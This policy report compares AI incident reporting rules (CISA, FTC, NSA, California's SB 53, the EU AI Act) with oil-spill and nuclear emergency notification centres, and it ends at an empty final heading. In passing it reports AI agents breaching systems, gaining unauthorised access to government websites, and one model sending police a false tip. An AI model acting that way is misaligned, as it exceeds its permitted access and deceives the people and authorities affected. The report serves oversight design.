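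CISA's new reporting form, released in November, asks for more detail so that analysts can connect incidents that look separate. Mascellino's account of the form mentions questions about malware, social engineering, hacking techniques and insiders, but none about AI models. CISA could easily add questions about whether an AI agent seemed to be involved and what addresses it used. In November, CISA also gave its staff guidance on what senior officials need to know about major risks (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA outlines internal plan to swiftly address cyber, infrastructure threats*). That guidance should include a frontier model out of control, so that the officer on duty knows to alert senior officials at any hour.

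**The FBI** mostly depends on voluntary reports from victims and companies. Federal privacy law lets a company give the government a user's messages in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury, but does not require it to. The FBI is a natural recipient when someone has used a model to commit a crime or has stolen a model. It would be less sure how to respond to an agent that acted without instructions, because it is unclear who, if anyone, has committed an offence.

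**The NSA** hears about compromises of military and intelligence systems. Defence contractors must also report certain cyber incidents to the Pentagon, so the NSA might learn second-hand about an attack on one of them. The NSA would be the best judge of whether a foreign government was behind a theft of model weights. It has no authority to take over a private company's servers, and a hospital under attack would have little reason to call it.

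**The FTC** receives breach notices from some lenders and other financial firms outside banking, which must report the loss of at least 500 customers' data within 30 days. It can ask a judge to stop a harmful practice, but preparing a case takes time. The agency is much better suited to finding out afterwards whether a company lied about its safeguards.

None of the five could, on its own authority, order a developer to switch off a model immediately. Federal planning for cyberattacks does not really provide for such an order either. A draft national response plan (CISA, 2025) divides the work into four parts: helping to protect systems, pursuing the attacker, supplying intelligence, and the victim's own response. CISA has long led the first part and the FBI the second. When the attacker is a developer's own agent, the quickest way to stop it is to phone the developer, but it is not obvious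 which agency would do so.

CISA looks like the best recipient for the first notice, because it has staff on duty overnight and already warns companies about attacks. It would need to reach CAISI's specialists outside office hours. Biological and chemical emergencies would also need other responders, although an operations centre should at least be able to find them.

### What federal officials learn without a reporting law

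By the end of September, OpenAI had notified 100 outside organisations of misbehaviour by its models, according to Duball, in addition to the unnamed authorities it contacted after the July breach. The notices covered cases in which a model had got past someone's security controls, might have disrupted an online service, or had otherwise harmed a website or service.

OpenAI's models had also gained unauthorised access to US government websites. An agency that learned of such an intrusion would have to tell CISA, so a company that notifies the agency can trigger a mandatory report even though the company itself is not required to make one. This works only if the developer notices the problem. In another Anthropic case, a model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the department in early October. The department complained about the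 delay, as Hoefer notes, but most of it came before Anthropic knew about the tip.

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* observes that the public learned of recent incidents only from independent researchers, the AI companies, the companies they had breached and government evaluators. None of these incidents became public through existing reporting laws.

In the cryptography case, companies approached the government before any harm occurred. In the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on December 5, 2026, the two companies confirmed that they had told the government about weaknesses they had found. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

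The New York Times had reported that the NSA asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The joint statement announced no pause. If the report is right, the information reached an agency that could understand it and that quickly made a specific request, which is a better result than most of the official routes have produced.

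SB 53 would not have required this notice, because a mathematical weakness that a model discovers is not one of its four kinds of critical safety incident. Cal OES could not have done much with the notice either. Only the federal government knows which of its classified systems depend on a particular encryption method, and it would have to repair them before the details became public.

The NSA has mixed motives because it both protects American communications and intercepts foreign ones. It may have reason to keep secret a weakness that a bank would want repaired at once. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), argues for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, since others may make the same discoveries. A law that named the NSA as the only recipient would give it great influence over whether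 weaknesses are disclosed.

The FTC has obtained information by compulsion. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an inquiry begun over the summer. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported that the agency wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

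Subpoenas can uncover incidents that a company would rather not discuss, as California's investigation of OpenAI apparently did. But the FTC has to know roughly what to ask for, and by October it was far too late to limit the July breach. The inquiry may also make companies less candid in voluntary reports. Hoefer points out that a frank account of what failed, and when engineers knew about it, is as useful to a prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident.

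The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, so a company's lawyers would want to know whether a report to the task force could end up in the FTC's files. The advice to limit liability, as Emergent describes it, might reassure them a little, but it would not bind state attorneys general or stop private lawsuits.

### Federal policy on state laws, and the bills in Congress

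The administration moved against state AI laws before it had any reporting system of its own. Executive Order 14365, dated December 11, 2025, aims for a national policy framework and criticises "onerous and excessive" state rules, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026). The order also directed the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone and broadcasting companies, to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. No such standard appears to be in force.

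On March 20, 2026, the White House sent Congress legislative recommendations titled National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence. They create no duties unless Congress acts on them. In August, KPMG still considered it unclear whether the administration would challenge the laws in California, New York and Illinois. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so developers must keep complying unless Congress or a court decides otherwise.

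Members of Congress have introduced or announced several bills since the July breach:

- A House bill from July would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*).
- Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler proposed security standards for AI agents in September (Sabin (2026), in *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*).
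- Senator Ed Markey proposed a federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks and failures of oversight at AI companies (Johnson (2026), in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*).
- A bipartisan bill from November would create a review board for cyber and AI incidents and bring CISA closer to technology companies (DiMolfetta (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*).

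Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were also negotiating a bipartisan AI safety bill in September, LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

The two boards would be well suited to receiving detailed reports, and could do the independent investigations that GovAI finds missing from current rules. They would be less useful for urgent calls, since investigators normally start once the emergency is over. The shutdown bill would give an official the power to switch off a dangerous model, but leaves open who would report the danger to that official.

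These bills will lapse if they do not pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, though their sponsors can reintroduce them. The parties still disagree about whether new law is needed. At a House hearing on December 2, Democrats signalled they would press for new rules, while Republicans complained that the government was not enforcing existing laws, according to *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026).

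A new House caucus on AI safety has some bipartisan support, with seven Republicans among its 26 founding members. The caucus plans to bring developers, independent experts and officials together to brief lawmakers quickly after an incident (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). These briefings would help Congress write better laws, but lawmakers cannot contain an incident themselves.

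### How California could accept federal reports instead

SB 53 allows a federal standard to replace California's own reporting rules. The text on Counsel Stack requires three steps:

1. A federal law, regulation or guidance document sets standards for reporting critical safety incidents that are substantially equivalent to California's, or stricter. It must also be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk.
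2. Cal OES adopts a regulation that designates the federal document.
3. A developer declares to Cal OES that it intends to comply by following that document.

Cal OES does not appear to have designated anything so far, and neither of the obvious candidates fits well. CIRCIA is meant to protect infrastructure from cyberattacks, and it would not cover a developer whose model had helped someone make a pathogen. The October guidance is voluntary, but that hurts its chances less than it might seem to, because SB 53 expressly accepts guidance documents. However, its definition of a control incident leaves out stolen weights and misuse by people, both of which can be critical safety incidents in California, so the agencies would have to add them before Cal OES could designate it.

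If Cal OES designated a voluntary federal document, the document would become binding on any developer that had chosen to follow it. SB 53 treats a failure to meet the designated standard as a violation of California law, so the state's Attorney General could sue over it, even if the federal agency that wrote the standard had no enforcement powers.

The clause covers the whole reporting section, including the 24-hour warning about imminent danger. Cal OES should therefore check that a federal standard would get a warning to someone near the victims just as quickly. Cal OES must revoke the designation if the standard no longer meets the conditions. If California shortened its deadline to 48 hours, as the state's November recommendations propose, a federal rule that allowed 72 hours would probably stop qualifying.

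A federal standard can qualify without requiring that reports go to California. Cal OES could then stop receiving reports, and its annual summary to the Legislature would contain even less. New York's law avoids this by requiring a copy of each federal report.

### Whether there should be one federal recipient

The best argument for a single federal recipient is that these incidents cross state lines almost immediately. An agent that a company is testing in San Francisco can be inside an Ohio hospital's network a minute later, and Cal OES has no authority there. A federal agency could warn every hospital in the country at once. It could also compare a report with classified intelligence, which might show that the buyer of stolen model weights works for a foreign military. A developer would file one report instead of four while its engineers are busy.

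The main argument against reporting to the federal government is political control. The leaders of the Super Intelligence Force answer to the president, and within about five weeks it apparently went from warning companies to advising agencies to be lenient with them. Both positions may have been sensible, but a company on good terms with the White House might expect a gentler response than others. State officials do not answer to the president, and several attorneys general demanded answers from OpenAI within weeks of the July breach.

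A sole recipient could also fail to act. During the 2025 government shutdown, CISA planned to send home about two-thirds of its staff. A report that arrived during a shutdown like that might wait, and nobody else would have a copy.

Healey (2026), in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?*, argues that policymakers should tie each reporting requirement to a public purpose. The government could then divide the work among several agencies. CISA's operations centre could take the first notice and alert responders, CAISI could study the technical details, and an investigative board could publish the lessons. State recipients could get that first notice automatically.

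Sending a single form to several recipients would give developers most of the simplicity they want, and the federal government would not be the only one informed. Congress could require this. In the meantime, Cal OES has some influence because it may refuse to designate any federal standard that does not give it copies of the reports. It would lose that influence if Congress overrode the state laws before creating a federal duty to report.

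## Incidents seen by deployers, cloud providers and users

Most AI incident laws require the developer to report, but a developer sees only part of what its model does. It can read its own logs, yet it may never learn that an agent deleted a payroll file on a customer's network. The company using the model, the cloud provider hosting it, the victim or an ordinary user may notice the harm first, as Hugging Face did in July, though only some of them have to report it.

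### Companies that use the model

A deployer knows things the developer's logs may not show, such as which files it told an agent to leave alone, or that a rejected job applicant was well qualified. In the EU, it will have to share some of this knowledge. Under Article 26(5) of the AI Act, a deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the system's provider, then any importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority (European Commission, *Article 26*).

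The Commission's draft guidance interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours, according to Taylor Wessing. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* explains that if the provider does not answer within 24 hours, its reporting duties pass to the deployer. This should keep a report from stalling when the provider doesn't respond. But those duties include an investigation, and a small clinic can hardly investigate software it cannot inspect.

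Article 26(5) also covers some dangers before any harm occurs. If a deployer has reason to think that using a system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must warn the authority and the provider or distributor, and suspend its use. The suspension may well do more good than the warning. Article 26(5) sets no deadline for the authority to act on the warning. *The Law of Stop* (2026) proposes that credible evidence from a deployer should trigger an official evaluation and a reasoned decision within a specified period.

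The biggest limit is that Article 26(5) applies only to high-risk systems. If a law firm's general-purpose agent broke into a court's computers, the firm would probably not have to report it under this article. The duty also starts on the same postponed dates as the provider's, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 26*. Police forces do not have to hand over sensitive operational data, so their reports might omit the most important facts.

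Deployers may also hesitate to report because doing so could raise questions about their own conduct. The Act requires them to follow the instructions for use and have competent people oversee the system, and an honest account of an accident could show that they did neither.

A deployer's report may go to a different office from the provider's. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the AI Office's exclusive authority over products that developers build on their own models does not extend to outside deployers. If a Spanish employer and Google both reported a fault in a Google hiring tool, the employer would report to the Spanish authority and Google to the AI Office. The Spanish authority would have to notify the Commission, whose staff could match the two reports if they checked for related ones.

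California has considered a much faster duty for deployers. An earlier version of Senate Bill 833, in the text on CalMatters' *SB 833* (2025), covered any entity whose conduct could materially affect critical infrastructure. It would have had to report harm involving AI to Cal OES within these periods:

- 4 hours for a continuing, urgent threat to public health or safety;
- 24 hours for a death or serious injury;
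- 72 hours for a significant disruption or a compromise of data;
- 14 days for anything else.

The report would have named the AI vendor, the software version and a contact person, none of which SB 53 requires. One flaw in the drafting was that the reporting periods started on a business day, so a power company that discovered an urgent threat on Saturday might have had until Monday to report it. The latest version of the bill appears to drop the reporting duty, and a committee held back the bill in August 2026.

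### Cloud providers

A cloud provider can see who is paying for a server, how much computing they use and where their traffic goes. It may also hold conversations that the model's developer never sees. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells access to other companies' models through its Bedrock service. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS keeps inputs and outputs for some models for up to 30 days to check for abuse, and does not share them with the developers.

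This separation is a selling point. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock security, privacy, and responsible AI* promises customers that their data is "never shared with model providers". Securosis' *AWS Destroyed the Value Proposition for Bedrock* complains that AWS broke that promise with one launch, and explains that the promise was why regulated companies and European organisations had chosen Bedrock. Sharing more data would help developers notice misuse, but many customers are paying for a service that shares less.

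The United States has no general law that requires a cloud provider to report harm done by a customer's AI. *How to Regulate the Cloud* (2025) calls the $600 billion market "unregulated and underanalyzed". The proposals closest to a reporting duty deal with who is training models. The Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* would make US cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report large training runs. A House bill from January, *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies* (2026), would also require identity checks. Neither would require a cloud company to report an agent that was attacking a hospital from its servers.

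EU law goes somewhat further. The NIS2 Directive covers cloud companies, but mainly for incidents that disrupt their own services. The Digital Services Act requires hosting services to tell the police promptly if they learn of a suspected crime that threatens someone's life or safety. This duty could cover a person using a rented model to plan a poisoning. It is less clear whether it would cover an AI agent acting without instructions, since there may be no crime to suspect.

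Cloud providers also have commercial reasons to stay quiet. They could lose a large customer by making a false accusation, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent all build models or own stakes in companies that do. Outside scrutiny of the cloud has weakened too. *Securing cloud infrastructure for AI* (Brackett, 2026) notes that in early 2025 the government dissolved the federal board that had investigated the 2023 compromise of Microsoft's email service.

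*Governing Through the Cloud* argues for giving cloud providers legal duties to keep records, verify what customers are doing and act against violations. The duty to act would be especially useful in an emergency, because a provider can cut off a server in minutes. Reporting the incident would still matter, since the same AI agent may also be running on a competitor's servers.

### Victims

Victims see the damage and often the method, but rarely the model involved. The laws that apply to them are mostly older ones about data and computer security. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, requires organisations to report a breach of personal data to a named authority within 72 hours, with fines for failing to do so. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites this as an example of a complete reporting duty.

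Relying on older laws is a problem because they were written for older kinds of harm. Schwab and colleagues observe that an AI incident, however severe, may trigger no report if it involves no personal data, service outage or suspicious payment. Suppose an agent broke into a chemical company and copied the recipe for a nerve agent precursor, but took no personal data and left every system running. The company would not have to report the theft under the GDPR, and a cybersecurity law might not count it as significant. The data protection authority might have received a report within three days if the agent had copied the staff directory instead.

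Some governments have adapted older reporting routes. India already had a six-hour deadline for reporting certain cyber incidents, and its guidelines now list AI-assisted exploitation among them. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority tells banks and others to file a report when the use of generative AI or deepfakes raises suspicion. These improvements take little effort because the forms, the recipients and the habit of reporting already exist.

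Victims can report an incident as AI-related only if they suspect that AI was involved, and many won't. A company that has just lost its customers' trust may not want to publicise a second reason for concern. An individual victim usually has no duty to report anything and may see no reason to tell an AI regulator after telling the police.

### Users and California's public channel

A user knows what happened after a conversation with a chatbot. The developer may have a record of the chatbot recommending a dose, but not of the user needing an ambulance an hour later. Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act requires the user to report what happened, and the Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use.

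SB 53 lets members of the public report a critical safety incident to Cal OES, and the agency's web page describes the submissions as confidential. But according to the text on Counsel Stack, the reporting mechanism must include the same four items for the public as for developers. These include why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident and whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model, and few people outside a developer could supply either.

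Cal OES "shall" review reports from developers but "may" review reports from members of the public, so it could legally leave the latter unread. Unread reports would not appear in the agency's annual summary. Nothing requires Cal OES to acknowledge a report, so the person who sent it might never know whether to try someone else.

The weaker wording makes sense because a public form attracts spam, pranks and complaints about ordinary chatbot mistakes, and the legal definition is so narrow that very few reports would meet it. But Cal OES cannot inspect developers' records, so an outside tip is one of the few ways it could learn of an incident that a developer had missed or hidden.

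Screening would also take less time than a full review. Screening 10,000 reports a year at five minutes each would take about 830 hours, roughly half of one employee's year. A million reports would need about 50 people, although software could filter out most of the obvious spam. Legislators could require Cal OES to screen every public report and leave the full review optional.

Complaints from the public have a similarly uncertain status under EU law. The AI Office may use its powers after a complaint about a product it supervises, even before it opens a formal investigation, but it does not have to. But if a national authority asks it to look into a suspected violation, the Office must say within four months whether it will act. A user with good evidence might do better to persuade a national authority to make that request.

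### Models that anyone can download

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can search its records after a warning, but it has no records for copies that other people have downloaded. If a criminal runs a downloaded copy at home, the victim may be the only other person who sees the incident. If the criminal rents servers, the cloud provider might be able to identify the model from its files, provided that contracts and privacy law allow the provider to inspect them.

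The legal duties are also weaker for these incidents. Under SB 53, as in the EU, the reporting period starts only if the developer learns of the incident. SB 53 encourages but does not require reports about models below the frontier threshold, which include many downloadable models. The EU's AI Act does not apply to models developed and used solely for scientific research, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

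A developer that learns of an incident cannot switch off other people's copies. It could publish a safer version, ask download sites to put a warning on the old one and tell cloud providers what to look for. For these models, reporting an incident to the police and the cloud provider may therefore be more urgent than reporting it to the developer.

One advantage of open models for investigators is that anyone with suitable computers can test the same model and try to reproduce a failure without waiting for the developer's permission. The World Internet Conference calls for international arrangements to detect risks from open models promptly and trace who is responsible. Tracing will be harder than detection, since a copy need not carry any record of who is running it.

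### What twenty jurisdictions require

Outside the United States, China and the EU, observers of any kind, including developers, rarely have a duty to report AI incidents. As of July 30, 2026, Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU. Eight had no duty to report serious incidents caused by general-purpose AI: Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates. France and Germany had none of their own and relied on EU law. The study covers rules aimed at AI, so a hacked company in Canada may still have to report under ordinary privacy law.

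Schwab and colleagues found 27 provisions in the other jurisdictions that impose or recommend some form of reporting. They tested each for a recipient, a trigger, a deadline and a consequence for failing to report. Nineteen had no stated consequence, and only three had both a deadline and a consequence. Outside the EU, no provider had a binding duty to report serious AI incidents. The provisions that exist mostly apply to someone else:

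| Country | Who reports | What they report | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Online intermediaries | Material involving offences that another law makes reportable | Binding, but with no deadline |
| South Korea | Financial companies | AI incidents that have become or may become a systemic risk | Voluntary guidelines |
| Brazil | Courts | Adverse events involving generative AI, within 72 hours | Binding within the judiciary |
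| Japan | Government bodies and their suppliers | Incidents with AI bought for government use | Guidance that creates no legal duty |

South Korea's wording is unusually good for early warning because a concern that an incident may occur is enough for a report. However, a company that ignores the wording faces no stated consequence.

Every duty in the study requires one actor to report only on what it controls, such as a provider on its own model or a public body on itself. None requires anyone to combine reports from different companies. Schwab and colleagues conclude that a harm visible only in the aggregate, such as the same failure in several models, has no recipient in their sample. They classify all the EU's reporting provisions as duties on providers, so they seem not to have counted Article 26(5). That article would still fit the pattern, because a deployer reports only on its own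 use of a system.

In a case like the July breach, a law could require both companies to report and still fail if the reports went to different offices that never compared them.

### Public databases and flaw reports

Volunteers, researchers and an international organisation have tried to compile broader records of AI incidents. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases, covering January 2016 to September 2026. About two-thirds came from the OECD's monitor, which groups news stories about AI. The rest came from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, a similar collection, both of which accept public submissions.

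The databases rely heavily on the press, so they miss incidents that no journalist heard about and overrepresent large companies in English-speaking countries. Companies themselves disclose few incidents publicly. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 of the incidents with companies' mandatory filings with US financial regulators, and found that the company involved had reported only 33 of them (1.7%). These filings exist to inform investors, and companies may have told other agencies privately, so the figure does not show how often companies report to safety regulators.

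In their filings, companies mentioned the relevant type of risk for 67% of incidents in which a system failed or came under attack, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. They may mention societal harms less often because no particular person can sue over a less trustworthy internet, as someone injured by a faulty product can.

Officials pay some attention to this work. The European Commission wants its own incident monitoring to match the OECD's framework where possible, according to Freshfields. It is hard to tell whether a database entry has led an agency to act, because most entries come from news stories that the agency could have read itself. Allmendinger and colleagues credit pressure from regulators, courts and the press for changes such as Cruise's software recall. The robotaxi company recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles after an accident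 in 2023. A database built from news is a poor way to learn of new incidents, but a good place to check whether something similar has happened before.

Software security researchers can report flaws before they cause harm. They tell the software's maker privately and publish the details once the maker has had time to repair the flaw. Some AI researchers have proposed a similar system for models, with a standard reporting form, legal protection for people who test models in good faith, and a centre that forwards each report to every developer whose models may share the flaw. Forwarding could be very valuable because a trick that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others. But the reports would go mainly to developers, so a government would still need its own source of information about flaws that a developer declined to fix.

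### Whether more observers should have to report

Extending the reporting duty to deployers and cloud providers seems worthwhile if the trigger is narrow. They should have to report when they know that an AI system is causing serious harm or is about to, whether or not it counts as high-risk. A duty to report anything suspicious would be a mistake, because cloud providers constantly see strange traffic, much of it from customers testing their own security. A company that could be fined for missing one real attack would have reason to report hundreds of harmless events.

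Reporting should remain voluntary for ordinary users. Most could not tell a dangerous failure from an annoying one, and it would be unfair to punish them for guessing wrong.

Duplicate reports are a smaller problem than they appear, because if a deployer, a cloud provider and a victim all report the same attack, the recipient gets three sets of evidence about it. The recipient does need a way to tell that the reports describe the same attack. That is a good reason to send them all to the office that receives the developer's report, and to include the times and network addresses involved in each one.

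Privacy is the most serious objection, especially for cloud providers, because their customers include hospitals, law firms and newspapers. US law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material that they find but does not require them to search for it, and the same limit would suit AI incidents. Removing names from the records would not be enough protection. Sidhu and colleagues point out that attackers can sometimes recover sensitive information from data that a company has tried to anonymise. A first notice could leave out the conversations and give only the time, the account, the model and the systems under attack, which is most of what a duty officer would need immediately.

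## Round-the-clock centres for chemical and nuclear emergencies

A company that spills oil into an American river must immediately phone a duty officer, at any hour, and the officer must alert an official who can take charge of the response. Nuclear plants have a similar line to their regulator. In California, chemical companies call the State Warning Center, which is part of Cal OES, the agency that receives AI incident reports under SB 53. These centres' long record of taking urgent calls is a good guide to what an AI equivalent would need.

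### Oil and chemical spills

The National Response Center takes reports of oil, chemical, radiological and biological releases anywhere in the United States. Coast Guard staff answer its phone day and night, according to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The person in charge of a ship or facility must call as soon as they know of an oil discharge, as the EPA fact sheet *Oil Discharge Reporting Requirements* explains.

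The trigger for reporting an oil spill is a visible sheen on the water, which a deckhand can spot without knowing how much oil escaped or why. The trigger for other hazardous substances varies, according to the Federal Emergency Management Agency's page *National Response Center (NRC)*. The officer who takes the call asks about the size and nature of the release and the facility or vessel involved.

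Watch officers at the National Response Center, which describes itself as "not a response agency", relay each report to state emergency commissions and to an on-scene coordinator, a federal official whom the EPA or the Coast Guard has assigned to that area in advance. According to the *National Response System Flowchart*, the coordinator finds out what the company and local responders are doing and decides how much federal help they need. If the company is doing too little, the coordinator can order it to do more.

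The centre receives about 30,000 notifications a year according to FEMA, and HSToday reported 25,760 for 2019, which works out to 70 to 80 a day. It has no more power over a polluter than Cal OES has over an AI developer, but it must pass each report to recipients the government chose in advance.

### The Enbridge pipeline spill

On July 25, 2010, a pipeline owned by the Canadian company Enbridge burst in a wetland in Marshall, Michigan. About 843,000 gallons of crude oil escaped, and some of it reached the Kalamazoo River. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what happened.

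| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| July 25, 5:58 p.m. | The pipeline ruptures during a planned shutdown, and alarms appear in Enbridge's control room |
| 9:25 p.m. | A resident calls 911 about a strong smell of gas or oil |
| 10:54 p.m. | Firefighters leave without finding the source |
| July 26, 4:04 a.m. | Enbridge restarts the pipeline and pumps oil for about an hour |
| 7:20 a.m. | Enbridge restarts it again, for about half an hour |
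| 11:17 a.m. | A gas utility worker phones Enbridge to report oil on the ground, and the control room closes valves a minute later |
| 1:09 p.m. | An Enbridge supervisor calls the National Response Center and spends about six minutes on hold |
| 1:33 p.m. | After calling again and waiting again, the supervisor reports the spill |
| 1:47–1:49 p.m. | The National Response Center notifies 16 federal and state agencies |
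| 4:32 p.m. | The first EPA coordinator reaches Marshall |
| July 27, 8:15 p.m. | The federal coordinator formally orders Enbridge to stop the flow of oil and clean it up |

The National Response Center took 16 minutes to alert everyone on its list after receiving the report. Enbridge had taken more than 17 hours to recognise the rupture, and then over two more hours to report the spill. Its response plan assumed that staff would spot a leak and close the valves within eight minutes. The duty to call immediately did not apply overnight, because it covers only companies that know they have a spill.

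The control room had plenty of warning, but its staff attributed the alarms to a bubble of vapour in the line, which is common and harmless. During the first restart, one operator said that either the line had drained "or else I'm leaking". Company procedure was to shut down if the bubble hadn't cleared within 10 minutes, but the staff kept pumping for most of an hour and tried again later that morning. Of the oil that escaped, 81% was pumped during the two restarts.

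OpenAI's on-call staff made a similar judgement on June 27, 2026, when they let a hacking test continue after an alert. In both cases there was an innocent explanation, and stopping would have been inconvenient. A deadline that starts when a company understands what has happened won't correct this kind of mistake. Enbridge's 10-minute rule required a shutdown while the cause was still in doubt, so it might have corrected the mistake if the staff had followed it.

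On the morning of July 26, an Enbridge regional manager saw no need to send anyone to walk the line, partly because "we haven't had any phone calls". Residents had been calling 911 for almost 13 hours, but their reports had not reached Enbridge. Firefighters had searched with a gas detector that probably could not detect crude oil unless the detector was very close to the source, and the dispatcher told later callers that a crew had already investigated. Seven more calls came in after 11:33 p.m. If the dispatcher had taken these as a sign of a continuing leak and phoned the local pipeline operators, that might have prevented most of the spill.

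The response after the report was also weak. Enbridge's plan relied on contractors who were more than 10 hours away, and EPA staff had to give the company the names of closer ones. The federal pipeline regulator had approved the plan, but it had the equivalent of one and a half full-time employees to oversee 450 such plans. Training was more useful than the plan. On the first day, a crew used spare plastic pipe to build a dam that held back the floating oil and let the water underneath flow through, a method they had learned in drills but never used in a real emergency.

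### Nuclear plants: deadlines from 15 minutes to eight hours

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, initials it shares with the spill centre) runs an operations centre in Maryland. Each plant has an emergency plan, approved in advance, that sets out which conditions put it in which emergency class. The four classes, from least to most serious, are roughly as follows:

- **Notification of unusual event:** a possible reduction in the plant's level of safety.
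- **Alert:** an actual or possible substantial reduction in safety.
- **Site area emergency:** an actual or likely major failure of the systems that protect the public.
- **General emergency:** actual or imminent severe damage to the reactor core, with a possible loss of containment.

The plant must report any of these to the NRC within an hour of declaring it. Less serious events have longer deadlines, according to *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* in eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. A separate rule, eCFR's *Notification of physical security events*, sets the 15-minute deadline for attacks.

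| Deadline | Examples of what the plant must report |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | The plant starts its security response to an actual or imminent attack, or officials warn it of one expected within 12 hours |
| 1 hour | The plant declares an emergency class, or departs from its technical operating limits to deal with an emergency |
| 4 hours | Its safety rules require the reactor to shut down, or it plans a press release about a safety event |
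| 8 hours | A main safety barrier is seriously degraded, or the control room loses many of its instruments |

Almost none of these triggers requires anyone to have been hurt. They describe the state of the plant, which operators can read from their instruments. Losing the instruments is also reportable, which makes sense because operators without them cannot rule out something worse. The press release trigger is a useful addition because it takes no technical judgement.

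In an emergency, a nuclear plant first notifies the state and local authorities, who would have to evacuate a town, and calls its regulator, the NRC, immediately afterwards. Federal planning rules have long required plants to be able to reach those authorities within 15 minutes of declaring an emergency. The same order would suit an emergency involving an AI agent inside a water plant.

A first notice can be very short. For an attack, the caller gives the name of the facility and briefly describes what is happening. While the event continues, the plant must immediately report any worsening, the results of its assessments, whether its protective measures are working, and "information related to plant behavior that is not understood". It must keep a phone line open if the NRC asks, and from the alert level upwards it must switch on a data link to the regulator within an hour. Few engineers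 like to tell a regulator that they don't understand their own plant, but the rule requires it, and a similar rule would suit frontier models well.

The NRC says its operations centre is staffed at all hours by employees trained to evaluate reports as well as take them. The centre's procedures call for at least two qualified officers on duty. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Like Bonnie Tyler, NRC is Holding Out for a HERO* reported that it was running with fewer than two in 2017.

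The NRC expects about 563 event notifications a year from reactors and other nuclear sites, or about three every two days, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026). The vast majority do not trigger its incident response programme. A licensee that later decides it had nothing to report can retract its notification. The NRC has also proposed dropping some non-emergency notifications, so even a mature system can collect reports it does not need.

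When a call reports a serious emergency, people with clear powers are ready to act. At a nuclear plant, the operators shut down the reactor, state and local officials decide whether residents should shelter or leave, and the NRC can order the plant to stop operating.

### California's State Warning Center

California requires businesses that handle hazardous materials to report any significant release immediately to the State Warning Center and to 911 or a local agency, according to Cal OES's *Spill Release Reporting*. They must also report a threatened release, such as from a tank that is about to fail. The duty applies to individual employees too. The caller needs to say who, what, when and where, and a written account follows later.

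The officers on duty, called emergency notification controllers, also watch for wildfires, power cuts, train derailments and mass shootings, according to Cal OES's *Shining a Spotlight on Staff*. According to Cal OES's *Attachment A*, the controllers also receive reports from nuclear plants, earthquake monitors and the electricity grid operator, and can reach county warning points, sheriffs and state agencies by phone, radio and satellite.

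The centre handles thousands of notifications a year and keeps 24-hour contacts for local governments, state agencies and infrastructure operators, according to Cal OES's *2024 Emergency Preparedness and Response Planning Report* (2024). An engineer who found an AI agent in a water utility's controls at 2 a.m. would need those contacts. Cal OES can also assign tasks to any state agency in a disaster, and all its employees must be available for emergency duty.

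Under the California Government Code, Cal OES "shall immediately inform" a list of agencies when it receives a spill report. For some oil spills, the list includes the State Lands Commission and the California Coastal Commission. Under SB 53, Cal OES "may transmit" an AI incident report but is not required to, however serious the incident.

Cal OES does not appear to have connected its AI portal to the State Warning Center. The portal takes reports online, and the page that links to it lists no phone number for urgent AI reports. That page does list a phone number and email address for cyber incidents, but these go to Cal-CSIC, and the page does not include the hours when someone answers. Cal OES may well have an internal arrangement for waking an official when a grave report arrives, but a developer filing one at night would have no way of knowing.

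### What an AI version would need

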